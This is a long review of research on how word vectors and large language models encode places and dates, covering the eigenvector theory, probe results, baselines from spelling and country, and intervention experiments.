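Places need two dimensions. On an evenly spaced grid of towns, the slowest waves would be one that rises from west to east and another that rises from south to north. Faster waves bend the resulting map into a curved sheet. The proofs don't apply to the American states, which are unevenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues calculated the patterns numerically. They assumed that the association between two of the 48 contiguous states depends only on the distance between their centres and falls off exponentially, and computed the eigenvectors of the resulting table. They then compared these eigenvectors with the patterns in Wikipedia word vectors, in the vectors from a model that represents whole texts, and in the activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

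The patterns looked well matched, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers chose the strength and reach of the association by eye, although they report that the choice makes little difference. They also left out Gemma's strongest pattern because it separated states with two-word names, such as West Virginia and New York, from the others. A large model's main way of distinguishing the states may therefore have nothing to do with geography.

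The theory also explains why maps made from word counts tend to be inaccurate in particular places. In calculations on a grid, the centre was accurate but the edges were distorted.

### Why a straight-line formula can read a coordinate from waves

If the vectors contain waves, it may seem odd that a linear probe can recover a year or a latitude from them, since it can only add up weighted numbers. It works because a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. Let x run from −1 at the start of the range to 1 at the end. Then

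x = (2/π) × [sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …]

With only the first wave, the best probe accounts for 61% of the variation in x (an R² of 0.61). The second wave raises R² to 0.76, the third to 0.83, and ten waves give 0.94. When n is large, n waves leave out roughly 0.61/n of the variation. Each wave takes up two dimensions of the vectors, one for the sine and one for the cosine, so for a one-dimensional quantity like x, doubling the number of dimensions in the vectors roughly halves the squared error.

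Karkada and colleagues proved a general version of this. The squared error in reading a D-dimensional coordinate from vectors cut down to r dimensions shrinks at least as fast as r^(−1/D). A map has D = 2, so halving this bound takes four times as many dimensions. By their formula, reaching an R² of about 0.94 for latitude and longitude would take roughly 300 to 400 dimensions, far fewer than the 4,096 or more in Llama-2's activations.

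The theorem assumes that words are evenly spaced on a range that wraps round and that slow waves always outrank fast ones. It describes the best probe we could fit if we knew every word's true coordinate, so it shows that a good probe exists but not that a probe fitted to some words will work on others. To test the prediction, the team fitted probes to 60 randomly chosen years between 1900 and 2020 and tried them on the remaining 60. The error on the fitted years fell at about the predicted rate as the team added dimensions. At 60 dimensions, the probe had as many weights as examples and could fit them perfectly, but its error on the other years rose sharply. A penalty on large weights, like the one Gurnee and Tegmark used, removed that spike.

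Vectors for whole texts seem to have a similar structure. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) built a time axis from a few early and late examples and found that it put other texts in roughly chronological order.

### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

So far, the circle seems to depend on how often the months occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues tested this by removing that information from the Wikipedia table. They set every entry for a pair of months to zero, the value that chance predicts, which changed 144 of the table's 625 million entries. They then computed new vectors with 1,000 numbers per word.

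The months still formed a circle in the right order. The plot left out "May" because its use as a common verb distorts its vector. The similarities between the new vectors also came close to the original month-with-month entries, which the new calculation had not used.

The information came from the rest of the vocabulary. In the worked example, a word that peaks in January, such as "ski", has a PMI of 0.28 with "January" and −0.39 with "July". For a word that peaks in July, such as "beach", the values are reversed. April and October both have a PMI of zero with each of these words, so distinguishing them takes a third word that peaks in April, perhaps "Easter". The months can therefore be placed by their relations to other words, without using their relations to one another, much as Recchia and Louwerse placed cities by their associations with known places.

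Karkada and colleagues confirmed this with much smaller tables. They used only the 12 months and 10 seasonal words, again with zeros for every pair of months, and recovered the circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order. Adding more seasonal words reduced the error, roughly halving it each time the number of words quadrupled. The team had picked the most seasonal words by comparing their vectors with the months' vectors, so the choice relied on some knowledge of the calendar. But words picked at random from the vocabulary also helped, though less, which suggests that seasonal information is widespread.

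### The eigenvalue gap

The team's mathematical argument for this robustness is that deleting a few entries has little effect when many words share the same variable. Suppose there are 1,200 seasonal words, 100 for each month, including the months' own names. The full table then repeats each entry of the 12 by 12 table 100 times in each direction, and the eigenvalue of the yearly wave grows from 1.97 to 197. A month's coordinate on this wave is a weighted sum over all 1,200 words, divided by the eigenvalue. Deleting the months' entries for each other removes 12 terms, which together contribute 1.97 out of 197, or 1%. The months' coordinates therefore shrink by about 1%, and their order stays the same.

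The general proof uses the Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result that limits how far a change to a table can rotate an eigenvector. The limit is roughly the size of the change divided by the gap between the eigenvector's eigenvalue and the next one. In the example, the next positive eigenvalue is below 2, so the gap is about 195, and a change of size 1.97 can rotate the yearly waves by only about a degree. As the number of seasonal words increases, the gap grows in proportion while the size of the deletion stays fixed, so the limit on the rotation shrinks.

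This argument holds only if the vectors are short. Vectors with as many numbers as there are words in the vocabulary could reproduce the edited table exactly, zeros included. Vectors of 1,000 numbers can keep only the strongest patterns, and a small patch of zeros is not one of them. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a similar effect in a small neural network that they trained to compress and then reconstruct lists of the words that occur in passages of Wikipedia. When the network had few dimensions, the months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" lying in the direction of the months they occur with. With more dimensions, each month moved towards a direction of its own, and the circle disappeared.

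Deleting every sentence that mentions two months would not remove the calendar from the corpus, because thousands of other words depend on the season. Karkada and colleagues edited the table of counts, not the articles, but the same reasoning should apply to deleting sentences. They cite an earlier study in which Chiang and colleagues deleted every sentence containing both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen", and the word vectors could still solve analogies involving the pair.

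### Where the symmetry fails

Translation symmetry is an idealisation, as the kinks at the world wars show. Geography breaks it too. Two towns on opposite sides of a border probably occur together less often than two equally close towns in one country, and the Middle Eastern map of Louwerse and colleagues, which mostly sorted cities by country, suggests that the effect can be large. The simplest version of the theory also assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues. The real Wikipedia table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and even the worked example had one at −0.16. The team proved a version that allows for negative eigenvalues, but the plotted predictions use the simpler assumption. Those predictions match the relative sizes of the waves but usually miss the overall scale.

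The seasonal model is also too simple, because real words differ in more than their season. Karkada and colleagues extended it to words with yes-or-no attributes, such as being royal or female, and showed that the seasonal waves still appear as separate eigenvectors. The extension assumes that season and attributes affect co-occurrence independently, which probably isn't true of words such as "Christmas" and "Santa".

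Storan and colleagues generalised the theory to other kinds of symmetry, including rotations of a sphere. If the association between two stars depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the three slowest waves are the three coordinates of a point on a sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found that language models place 188 stars and constellations on such a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations of one of these models, Mistral Large 2, and found both the sphere and the faster waves that the theory predicts.

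They also looked for the sphere in word counts. They found no trace of it in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, but they did find it in four old guides to stargazing, totaling 131,000 words, though it was much fainter than in the model. The researchers had picked these four from 24 astronomy books because their counts already correlated with positions in the sky, so the result doesn't show that writing about astronomy usually contains the layout. They acknowledge that many families of words will have no such symmetry.

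### From word vectors to large models

The proofs apply to static word vectors, so the claim that they also explain the activations of large models rests on resemblance. Karkada and colleagues plotted Gemma's activations for months and years beside the predicted curves, and the two matched well. They suggest this is because large models learn which words occur together before they learn more complicated patterns. But large models also do things the theory doesn't cover. In Gemma, "May" sits off the circle when it appears alone, but in the prompt "The month of the year is May" it moves towards its proper place from layer to layer, as the model uses the context to rule out the verb. Gemma also splits years into separate digits, so its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble one another for reasons unrelated to time.

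The theory predicts where the words lie, but a smooth curve drawn through them may not mean anything between the points. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this for the days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B. If the circle were a continuous record of time, "late on Monday" should lie part of the way towards Tuesday. Adding a clock time did shift a day's position, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, though they don't dispute that the arrangement may come from correlations in the training text. Calendar dates may be different, because a corpus contains names for the points between the months. When Karkada and colleagues treated phrases such as "January 1"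 as single words, all 365 dates fell along the predicted curves.

A more serious difficulty for the theory is that a map can also arise without any co-occurrence pattern. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the direction from one city to another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver, using pairs drawn from the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States. Each pair appeared only once, so nearby cities did not occur together more often than distant ones. The network still developed a map, and a linear probe fitted to some cities located others with an R² of 0.98. This is probably because subtracting coordinates is an efficient way to work out directions. The network also needed the map to do the task. Accuracy fell from 98% to 22% when the researchers removed the dimensions that encoded the coordinates, but was still 93% when they kept only those dimensions.

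In the text that large language models train on, people mention neighbouring cities together and also write about which city lies north of which. A map in a model's activations could come from either kind of evidence or both, and Prieto and colleagues leave telling them apart to future research.

A neuron in a language model computes one weighted sum of the activations and, depending on the result, adds a fixed pattern to them. If its weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's, the neuron reads or writes roughly the quantity that the probe predicts. One neuron in the smallest Llama-2 had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books, although nobody had trained it to track dates.

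They then gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", so that the next digit would give the decade. They held the neuron at a fixed value while the model processed each prompt, and repeated this for a range of values. For all three works they tried (a song, a film and a book), changing this one neuron changed the predicted decade. This clearly shows that the neuron can influence a date, but three famous works are too few to show how often changing it would work.

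## What do language models encode about places and dates, and do they use it?

Static word vectors contain a rough map because word counts do, so we might expect a language model trained on similar text to contain one too. The first searches found very little. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) put the names of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants into short sentences such as "He lives in Rome". They ran these through GPT-2 and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in missing words rather than by predicting the next one. They then fitted linear probes on 80% of the cities to predict latitude and longitude, and tested them on the rest. The average error was between 2,500 and 5,000 km, more than the distance from Rome to Moscow.

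Liétard and colleagues shuffled the coordinates among the cities, so that Rome might get the position of Lima, and fitted new probes to the shuffled data. The real probes had 36% less error than these for GPT-2 and 56% less for the larger BERT, and static vectors from word2vec fell within the same range. Predicting whether two countries share a border was easier. A small neural network given the activations for both countries was right 81% to 87% of the time, against about 50% with shuffled data. Probes predicted coordinates more accurately from the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa than from the smaller ones, so text evidently contained more geography than the small models had learned.

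Gurnee and Tegmark also thought the results were weak because these models were small. The largest had about 345 million parameters (weights), while the largest Llama-2 has 70 billion, roughly 200 times as many.

### Six lists of names

Gurnee and Tegmark's R² of 0.91 for places across the world was the best linear-probe score in a larger set of experiments. They compiled three lists of places and three of dated items (people, works and headlines), and fitted separate probes for each list and each size of Llama-2.

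| List | Names | Quantity to predict | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 13 billion | R², 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude, longitude | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| United States places | 29,997 | latitude, longitude | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude, longitude | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
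| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The New York list includes schools, churches, bridges and housing projects, most of which few people have written about. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, and the list has at most 350 of them per decade to keep the twentieth century from dominating. Titles such as *It* are ambiguous, so the team added the creator's name, as in "Stephen King's It". They also put all of King's books in the same set, either fitting or testing, because otherwise a probe could have scored well just by associating his name with the 1980s.

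They recorded the activations at the last token of each name because the model reads from left to right. At "St." it hasn't yet reached the rest of "St. Peter's Basilica". A probe then has up to 8,192 weights per coordinate, which is enough to fit accidental patterns in the names it sees. Ridge regression limits this by choosing the weights that minimise

sum of squared errors + λ × (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

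If λ is zero, the probe can use weights of any size. If λ is very large, the weights shrink towards zero and every prediction moves towards the mean. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leaving out one example at a time and checking how well a probe fitted to the rest predicted it.

An R² of 0.91 still leaves 9% of the squared variation unexplained, so the probe's typical error is the square root of 0.09, or 30%, of the typical distance of places from their mean location. For New York, the typical error is 80% of the typical distance from the mean, so the probe does only a little better than placing every school and bridge at the centre of the city.

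The team used a second measure because an error of 500 km matters far more on the American east coast than in Siberia. For "Paris", for example, they calculated the share of names whose predicted positions were closer to the real Paris than the predicted position for "Paris" was. A perfect probe scores 0 and a random one 0.5. The largest model averaged 0.07 for the world, which means that in a list of 1,000 places, about 70 others would on average be placed closer to the target than the correct one. Its average for New York was 0.26.

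The probes improved steadily through the first half of the model's layers and then levelled off. The table gives results from 60% of the way through. Larger models did better on every list. Pythia, a family of open models with between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, did much worse than Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected this was because Pythia's corpus had 300 billion tokens, while Llama-2's had 2 trillion.

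They also tried a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 units. It raised the R² of the largest model from 0.91 to 0.93 for the world, lowered it from 0.36 to 0.31 for New York, and changed the other scores by less than 0.01. But in *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) found that nonlinear probes consistently did better on two smaller models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2, especially on GPT-Neo. Small models may encode the information in a form that a weighted sum can only partly recover.

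Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference to the probe scores. This makes sense if a model has to prepare for any continuation. The text after "Paris" might concern its weather, its mayor or its distance from London, so the location is useful even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Putting ten random tokens before the name or writing it in capitals noticeably lowered the scores. When Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a probe without one type of place, such as natural landmarks, and tested it on that type, the scores stayed fairly high. Whole countries left out of the fitting were harder to place.

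### How much is in the spelling?

A probe can guess roughly where a place is from its name alone, since "San" at the start suggests the Americas and "-grad" at the end suggests eastern Europe. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates how much of the probes' scores a predictor could reach from spelling alone. To check its calculations, it first repeated the New York probe on the smallest Llama-2 and got an R² of 0.218, compared with the original 0.219.

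For world and American places, spelling alone accounts for between half and two-thirds of the probe's R², so a fair test of the model is how much it adds to what spelling explains. If spelling gives an R² of 0.50 and the probe 0.88, for example, the probe has recovered 0.38 of the remaining 0.50, or 76%. The actual figures were between 63% and 77%, so information the model has about the places accounts for most of what spelling leaves unexplained.

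In New York, however, names often include a borough or a number that several buildings in the same complex share, and the scores are too low to distinguish knowledge of the city from use of these clues. The biggest model had its largest relative advantage on New York, which led Gurnee and Tegmark to suggest that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities. The advantage may also come from a larger model being better at using the clues.

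*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found little when it probed five layers of several models for the positions of places in Los Angeles. The researchers grouped the activations by similarity and plotted the groups on a map, where the groups from models without special training were scattered almost at random. Models that they had trained to connect descriptions with locations had lower errors. So ordinary training seems to give models a map that is good at the scale of countries but poor at the scale of streets.

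The newest models also encode positions in the sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, probed models with roughly 100 billion parameters for the positions of 188 stars and constellations. They fitted each probe to all but one of the objects and tested it on the one left out. The better models reached an R² of 0.65 to 0.85, with median errors of 12° to 21°, compared with typically 90° for a random guess. For scale, a fist at arm's length covers about 10° of sky. One model showed no significant result. The waves that Storan and colleagues predict for such a sphere appeared in the expected order in five of the seven models.

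### Colour

The same questions arise for qualities other than place and date, such as colour. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found a modest match for colour words using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that fits no weights to the activations. The researcher measures the distance between every pair of colours in CIELAB, a coordinate system in which distances roughly match how different two colours look to people. The researcher then measures the distances between the model's activations for the same colour words and compares the two sets. A model can therefore score well only if words for similar colours, such as "violet" and "purple", are already close together in its activations.

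Chen and colleagues applied this method to countries. For each country, they ranked the others by real distance and by distance in the activations, then measured how often the two rankings agreed on which of two countries was closer. The score is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. The average was about 0.21, which means the rankings agreed on roughly 60% of comparisons. The agreement was statistically significant for only a quarter of the countries tested. A probe fitted to the same activations produced recognisable maps. Geography is evidently one of many things that determine how close two names are in the activations, and the probe's weights are needed to isolate it.

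### Why a readable number might do nothing

None of these results shows that a model uses the information. Suppose a model stores each city's latitude in two activations, a₁ and a₂, but its later layers read only a₂. A probe that reads a₁ would predict latitude perfectly, even though changing a₁ would not affect the output. A probe could also predict a quantity that the model never stores as a separate feature, if a weighted sum of other features happens to track it.

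Real models sometimes encode a structure but can't use it for the task it seems suited to. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2's activations arrange the days of the week in a circle. But when they asked it questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, it got 8 out of 49 right, and random guessing would get about 7. Gupta and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, in which models had circles for cyclic concepts but did not calculate with them.

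It is easy to confuse what a model encodes with what it uses. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacob_drori (2024) asked whether models use a globe rather than a flat atlas, and fitted probes for the three-dimensional coordinates of landmarks. A good score would show that we can read a globe from the activations, but not that the model uses it. One commenter added that very simple models might give similar results because of the associations between nearby place names.

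Another way to test whether a model uses this information is to change its activations and see how the output changes. Researchers have done this for dates, populations, cities and days of the week, with effects that range from almost nothing to a complete change of answer.

### Changing the year

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons that carry the information their probes found. A neuron computes one weighted sum of the activations and, depending on the result, adds a fixed pattern back to them. If its weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's, the neuron reads or writes roughly the quantity that the probe predicts. The activation of one neuron in the smallest Llama-2 had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books, although nobody had trained it to track dates.

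They then gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", so that the next digit would give the decade. They ran each prompt with the neuron held at a range of fixed values. For all three works they tried (a song, a film and a book), changing this one neuron changed the predicted decade. The neuron can therefore influence a predicted date, but three famous works are too few to show how often changing it would have this effect.

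They also set individual neurons to zero and recorded where the model's predictions of Wikipedia text became worse. Turning off one space neuron worsened predictions most in descriptions of climate, where the probability of the right climate code fell by a factor of up to about 8 (an increase of 2.1 in log loss). Turning off another worsened predictions in sentences about the highest or oldest things in a region. In a sentence about Mount Etna, the word "Europe" became about seven times less likely. For one time neuron, the worst cases were mostly titles of albums from the early 1990s.

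These contexts are consistent with the neurons tracking place and time. But they are the ten worst cases for each neuron, selected from a large amount of text, so the average effect is probably far smaller. Gurnee and Tegmark treat a single neuron as a lower bound on what the model represents, because models usually spread a feature over many neurons.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024) ran a more systematic test in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. They asked Llama-2 models for numbers such as a person's birth year or a town's population, with 1,000 entities for each property. They then used partial least squares regression to find the few directions in the activations that vary most closely with the model's answers, right or wrong. For the 13-billion-parameter model, seven directions in the 5,120-dimensional activations predicted its answers about birth years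 with an R² of 0.91. R² was at least 0.79 for five of the six properties, but only 0.43 for altitude.

To test whether the directions mattered, they added a multiple of one of them to the activations around a person's name, over five neighbouring layers, and asked the question again. Without this change, the model correctly answered that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. As they added larger multiples of one birth-year direction, the answer moved to 1929, 1957, 1968 and finally 2012. In the opposite direction, it moved to 1882 and then stopped at 1880.

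Heinzerling and Inui repeated this with 100 entities per property that they hadn't used to find the directions, and measured how consistently a stronger push gave a larger number. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the answer always rises with the push and 0 if it tends neither to rise nor to fall. The correlation was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for altitude, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude.

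Altitude was the hardest property to read but one of the easiest to change, while longitude was easy to read and much harder to change. A high probe score is therefore a poor guide to how well an intervention will work, at least with this method. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the change. The model normally gives the German town of Zittau a population of 40,000. A small push raised that to 10 million, and stronger ones raised it to 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion, which were once the populations of China and the world. The rank correlation is 0.98 because the answers are in the right order, even though the increases are implausible for a town.

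The edits also affected answers to other questions. Pushing along the birth-year direction changed the death year, with a correlation of 0.68, which is partly reasonable because someone born in 1968 can't have died in 1950. But across all properties, the edits had an average effect of 0.58 on properties they weren't meant to change in the 13-billion-parameter model, against 0.85 on the intended property. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 0.53 and 0.65. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may have a general direction for small and large numbers, which the context turns into years, metres or inhabitants. If so, an edit to a person's birth year would partly be a push towards larger numbers in general. This would also explain why altitude was easy to change even though the directions predicted it badly.

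### Moving Tokyo

Chen and colleagues tested whether a model uses a city's position to work out which country the city is in. They fitted a probe to predict coordinates from GPT-Neo's activations. They then changed the activations in small steps, each in the direction that brought the probe's prediction closer to a chosen location.

In one experiment, researchers moved GPT-Neo's activations for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. A classifier they had trained to predict a city's country from the model's last layer then gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower scores to Japan, China and South Korea, but the changes were too small to alter its answer, which was still Japan. Because the classifier is not part of GPT-Neo, its scores show that the edit affected the last layer but not that it would change the text the model writes.

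A second experiment tested the model's next-word predictions. The prompt gave a city and its region and ended "is located in the country of". Moving the activations closer to the city's true position for 80 steps raised the model's accuracy by 0.0018, or about one more correct answer in 550. Moving them away from the true position lowered accuracy by 0.4959, to almost zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the model was already close to the best it could do.

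That may be right, but only the edit towards the true position has a natural stopping point, because the error can't go below zero. The edit away from it can continue indefinitely, and after 80 steps the activations may be unlike anything the model produces for a real city. A model in that state might fail at any task, whether or not it used coordinates. The team reports that random changes made no difference to the separate classifier, but describes no such check for the next-word test. The Tokyo experiment is better evidence because it tested a prediction about which countries should gain, though the effect was small.

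### Adding days to Monday

There is better evidence that models use what they encode about days and months. Engels and colleagues gave two models all 49 combinations of a starting day and an interval from one to seven days, and all 144 combinations of a month and an interval from one to twelve months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions right. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. Both failed at the same kind of sum written as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", so they weren't simply applying a general skill at remainders.

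In both models, the activations for the starting day or month formed a circle in calendar order. To test whether the models' answers depended on this circle, the team fitted a probe for it and then replaced, for example, Monday's point with Thursday's. They set everything else in the activations at that token to the average over all the prompts, so that only the circle contained information about the starting day. If the model calculates from the circle, it should now answer "two days from Monday" with "Saturday" instead of "Wednesday".

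They measured the result in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If one token's logit is x higher than another's, the model gives it eˣ times the probability. Intervening at Mistral's eighth layer put the new answer's logit 2.58 above the old one's on average, making the new answer about 13 times as likely. In the early layers of both models, changing only the circle worked almost as well as replacing all the activations with those for the other day.

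So these models can calculate with the circle, which no probe could have shown. They may not normally rely on it alone, though. When Engels and colleagues edited the circle, they averaged out the rest of the activations, because other parts of the model might also hold a copy of the day and interfere with the edit.

They also found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation a little towards Sunday, which they took as a sign that the circle records time continuously. Experiments by Gupta and colleagues in 2026 count against that reading. In one, they gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", where the next word should be a time. Moving the activation for Wednesday partway towards Thursday along the circle barely changed the predicted hour. A push of the same size in a different direction, which they had found by comparing early and late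 times, changed it by one to two hours. The model does use a representation of the time of day, but almost all of that representation lies outside the circle.

Days also behave like separate choices. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps, the output hardly changed near each day, then switched quickly to the next. Near the end of the model, the output changed more smoothly, probably because the activations there are closer to the final probabilities.

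Two other studies from 2026 examined whether the way a model encodes time or space is related to how well it reasons. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* fitted linear probes for the day, month and year in written dates, then compared each model's probe scores with its accuracy on tasks such as date arithmetic and time zone conversion. The link was generally strongest for the year, especially in English and Chinese. However, a better model may both encode dates more clearly and answer more accurately without one causing the other.

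*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) did intervene, on Qwen2.5-7B, using spatial reasoning problems. The probes reached an R² of no more than about 0.40, but replacing activations in the middle layers moved the answers in the expected direction. The study concludes that the model's encoding of space is fragmented and depends on the wording of the task. Both studies concern values that the model can read or calculate from the prompt, so they are better evidence about calculation than about what a model has learned from its corpus.

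### Land or water?

A much simpler way to test a model's map is to ask it questions and plot the answers. In August 2025, a LessWrong member called henry published *How does a blind model see the earth*, an informal experiment that Willison (2025), in *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?*, called a "micro-eval". The experiment uses a grid of points across the globe, usually two degrees apart, which makes about 16,000 points. The model gets the latitude and longitude of one point at a time, has to answer "Land" or "Water", and never sees the resulting map.

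Where possible, henry used the model's probabilities rather than its single answer. If a model gave "Land" a probability of 0.6 and "Water" 0.2, that point would score 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. When the probabilities weren't available, henry repeated the question, usually four times, and used the share of each answer.

This reverses the usual probing task, which starts from a name and predicts coordinates. It also requires no fitted weights, so none of the geography can come from a probe. The grid comes from outside the model, but its coordinates contain no information about where the coasts are.

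The map changes with model size in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series. The smallest model, with 500 million parameters, called everything land. At 1.5 billion, the north-east of the map began to differ from the rest. At 7 billion, large smooth patches appeared roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania should be, and Africa and South America became recognisable in a larger version. The best large models from other companies drew fairly sharp coastlines. Some mistakes remained. One reader noticed that Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model drew a huge Australia, and another noticed that many models drew New Zealand clearly but joined Madagascar to Africa.

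The small models mistakenly drew land as smooth ovals, which henry takes as evidence of some internal notion of geographical distance. If a model had only memorised the coordinates of individual places, henry argues, its map should have spots of land around well-known cities and nothing in between.

That is plausible, but part of the smoothness may come from asking about places by their coordinates. Coordinates are numbers, and a small network may treat similar numbers similarly, whatever they stand for. In an online discussion, a reader instead tested GPT-5 with what3words, a service that labels every small square of the Earth with three arbitrary words. Neighbouring squares have unrelated labels, so knowing one doesn't help locate the next. Given the label of a spot in Westminster, London, GPT-5 concluded that it was probably sea, even with access to web search. One of the Qwen maps also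 has a cross along the points where the latitude and longitude are the same number, which corresponds to nothing on Earth.

Other readers pointed out that the training text probably contains many coordinates, in Wikipedia articles and public databases. henry couldn't rule this out, and suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4.1 on artificial geographical data because its map was so good. A model that fills in the gaps between thousands of stated coordinates still does more than copy them, but its map would depend less on how people write about places than the maps Louwerse and Zwaan made from newspaper text.

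The post deliberately gives no scores, so readers can compare models only by looking at the maps. A model that draws a poor map may still have the information. A version of Qwen 2.5 that Alibaba had trained further for programming drew a much worse map than the ordinary version. One reader, who had asked GPT-4 in 2023 to draw individual countries in code, thought the drawings showed far more knowledge of geography than the model's answers about land and water.

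## Is it a map, or only knowledge of countries and centuries?

A probe can read latitude and longitude accurately from a model that contains nothing like a map. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this worry about their own results. Suppose a model's activations have a separate direction for each country, so that Oslo and Tromsø share a Norway direction and Cairo and Luxor share an Egypt direction. Suppose also that these directions are all at right angles to each other, so they don't encode that Norway is closer to Sweden than to Egypt. A latitude probe could still give the Norway direction a weight of 64 and the Egypt direction a weight of 27, roughly the latitudes of the two countries' centres. It would then put both Oslo and Tromsø at 64° north. The model would contain only a list of countries, and the probe would have learned the layout from the true latitudes used to fit it.

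A probe based only on each place's country would score very well. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this by assigning each place the average position of the training places in its true country. R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than the 0.91 of Gurnee and Tegmark's best linear probe. The same method with centuries gave an R² of 1.00 for year of death, because the historical figures span almost 3,000 years and differences within a century hardly matter on that scale.

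The comparison with spelling in *How High Is 0.6?* showed how much a probe adds to simpler information. If the simpler information is a place's country, a probe for world places can add at most 0.04 to R², and even the largest Llama-2 scores below what the country alone gives. We therefore can't tell from an R² for the whole world whether a model encodes anything finer than countries.

### Leaving out a country

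To test the worry, Gurnee and Tegmark refitted their probes leaving out one country at a time, then applied them to places in that country. If each country had only its own separate direction, a probe fitted without a country would have no reason to give that country's direction any weight, and should put all its places near the average position of places in the other countries. They did the same with states, boroughs and periods. The results below are for the largest Llama-2. The error is again the share of names placed closer to the target than the correct one, and 0.5 is chance.

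| List | Left out each time | Error when included | Error when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | a country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States places | a state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | a borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | a century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | a decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | a year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for world places more than doubled but stayed well below chance. Larger models had no clear advantage on this test, since the two smaller versions of Llama-2 scored 0.170 and 0.156. When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the countries left out of the probe's training, the predictions lay in roughly the right direction from the average of the training places, but in the wrong spot. They took this as weak evidence that the model encodes positions in its own coordinates, and that the probe memorises how to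 convert these into degrees.

The test is evidence against the model having only a separate direction for each country, but it doesn't rule out features for broader groups. If Norway is held out of the probe's training data, the activations for Oslo may still share a Scandinavian feature with those for Stockholm and Copenhagen, which the probe has learned from Sweden and Denmark to place in the north. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that there could be a hierarchy of such features that doesn't follow national borders.

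The dates are even harder to interpret. Leaving out a century barely raised the error, but the probe still had the centuries on either side to learn from. Someone who died in 1650 shares some vocabulary with people who died in 1580 and some with people who died in 1720, so a probe can place that person between the two groups even if the model has no continuous timeline.

### Word vectors as a comparison

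Barenholtz tested how much of the probes' success static word vectors could match. He used Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and historical figures, with the same training and test names and the same kind of probe, but replaced the activations with averaged word vectors. "Caspian Sea", for example, became the average of the vectors for "Caspian" and "Sea". Across three published sets of vectors, R² ranged from 0.50 to 0.59 for places and from 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

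These figures are lower than those first circulated. *New Paper*, MPCR Lab's announcement of the first version, reported 0.71 to 0.87 for city coordinates and birth years. The current version no longer includes an analysis of 272 cities.

Averaging is a crude way to represent a name, because "St. Peter's Basilica" becomes a mixture of what people write about saints, Peters and basilicas. Barenholtz therefore added vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which computes a static vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and from the articles it is linked with. This gives Paris in Texas a different vector from the French capital. The table covers the 5,984 test places that have such a vector. Each pair of figures gives latitude first, and "Order within countries" is a correlation, explained below.

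| What the probe reads | R² | Order within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48, 0.55 | 0.07, 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| fastText, words averaged | 0.59, 0.62 | 0.12, 0.08 | 3,038 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61, 0.66 | 0.13, 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.25, 0.11 | 2,448 km |
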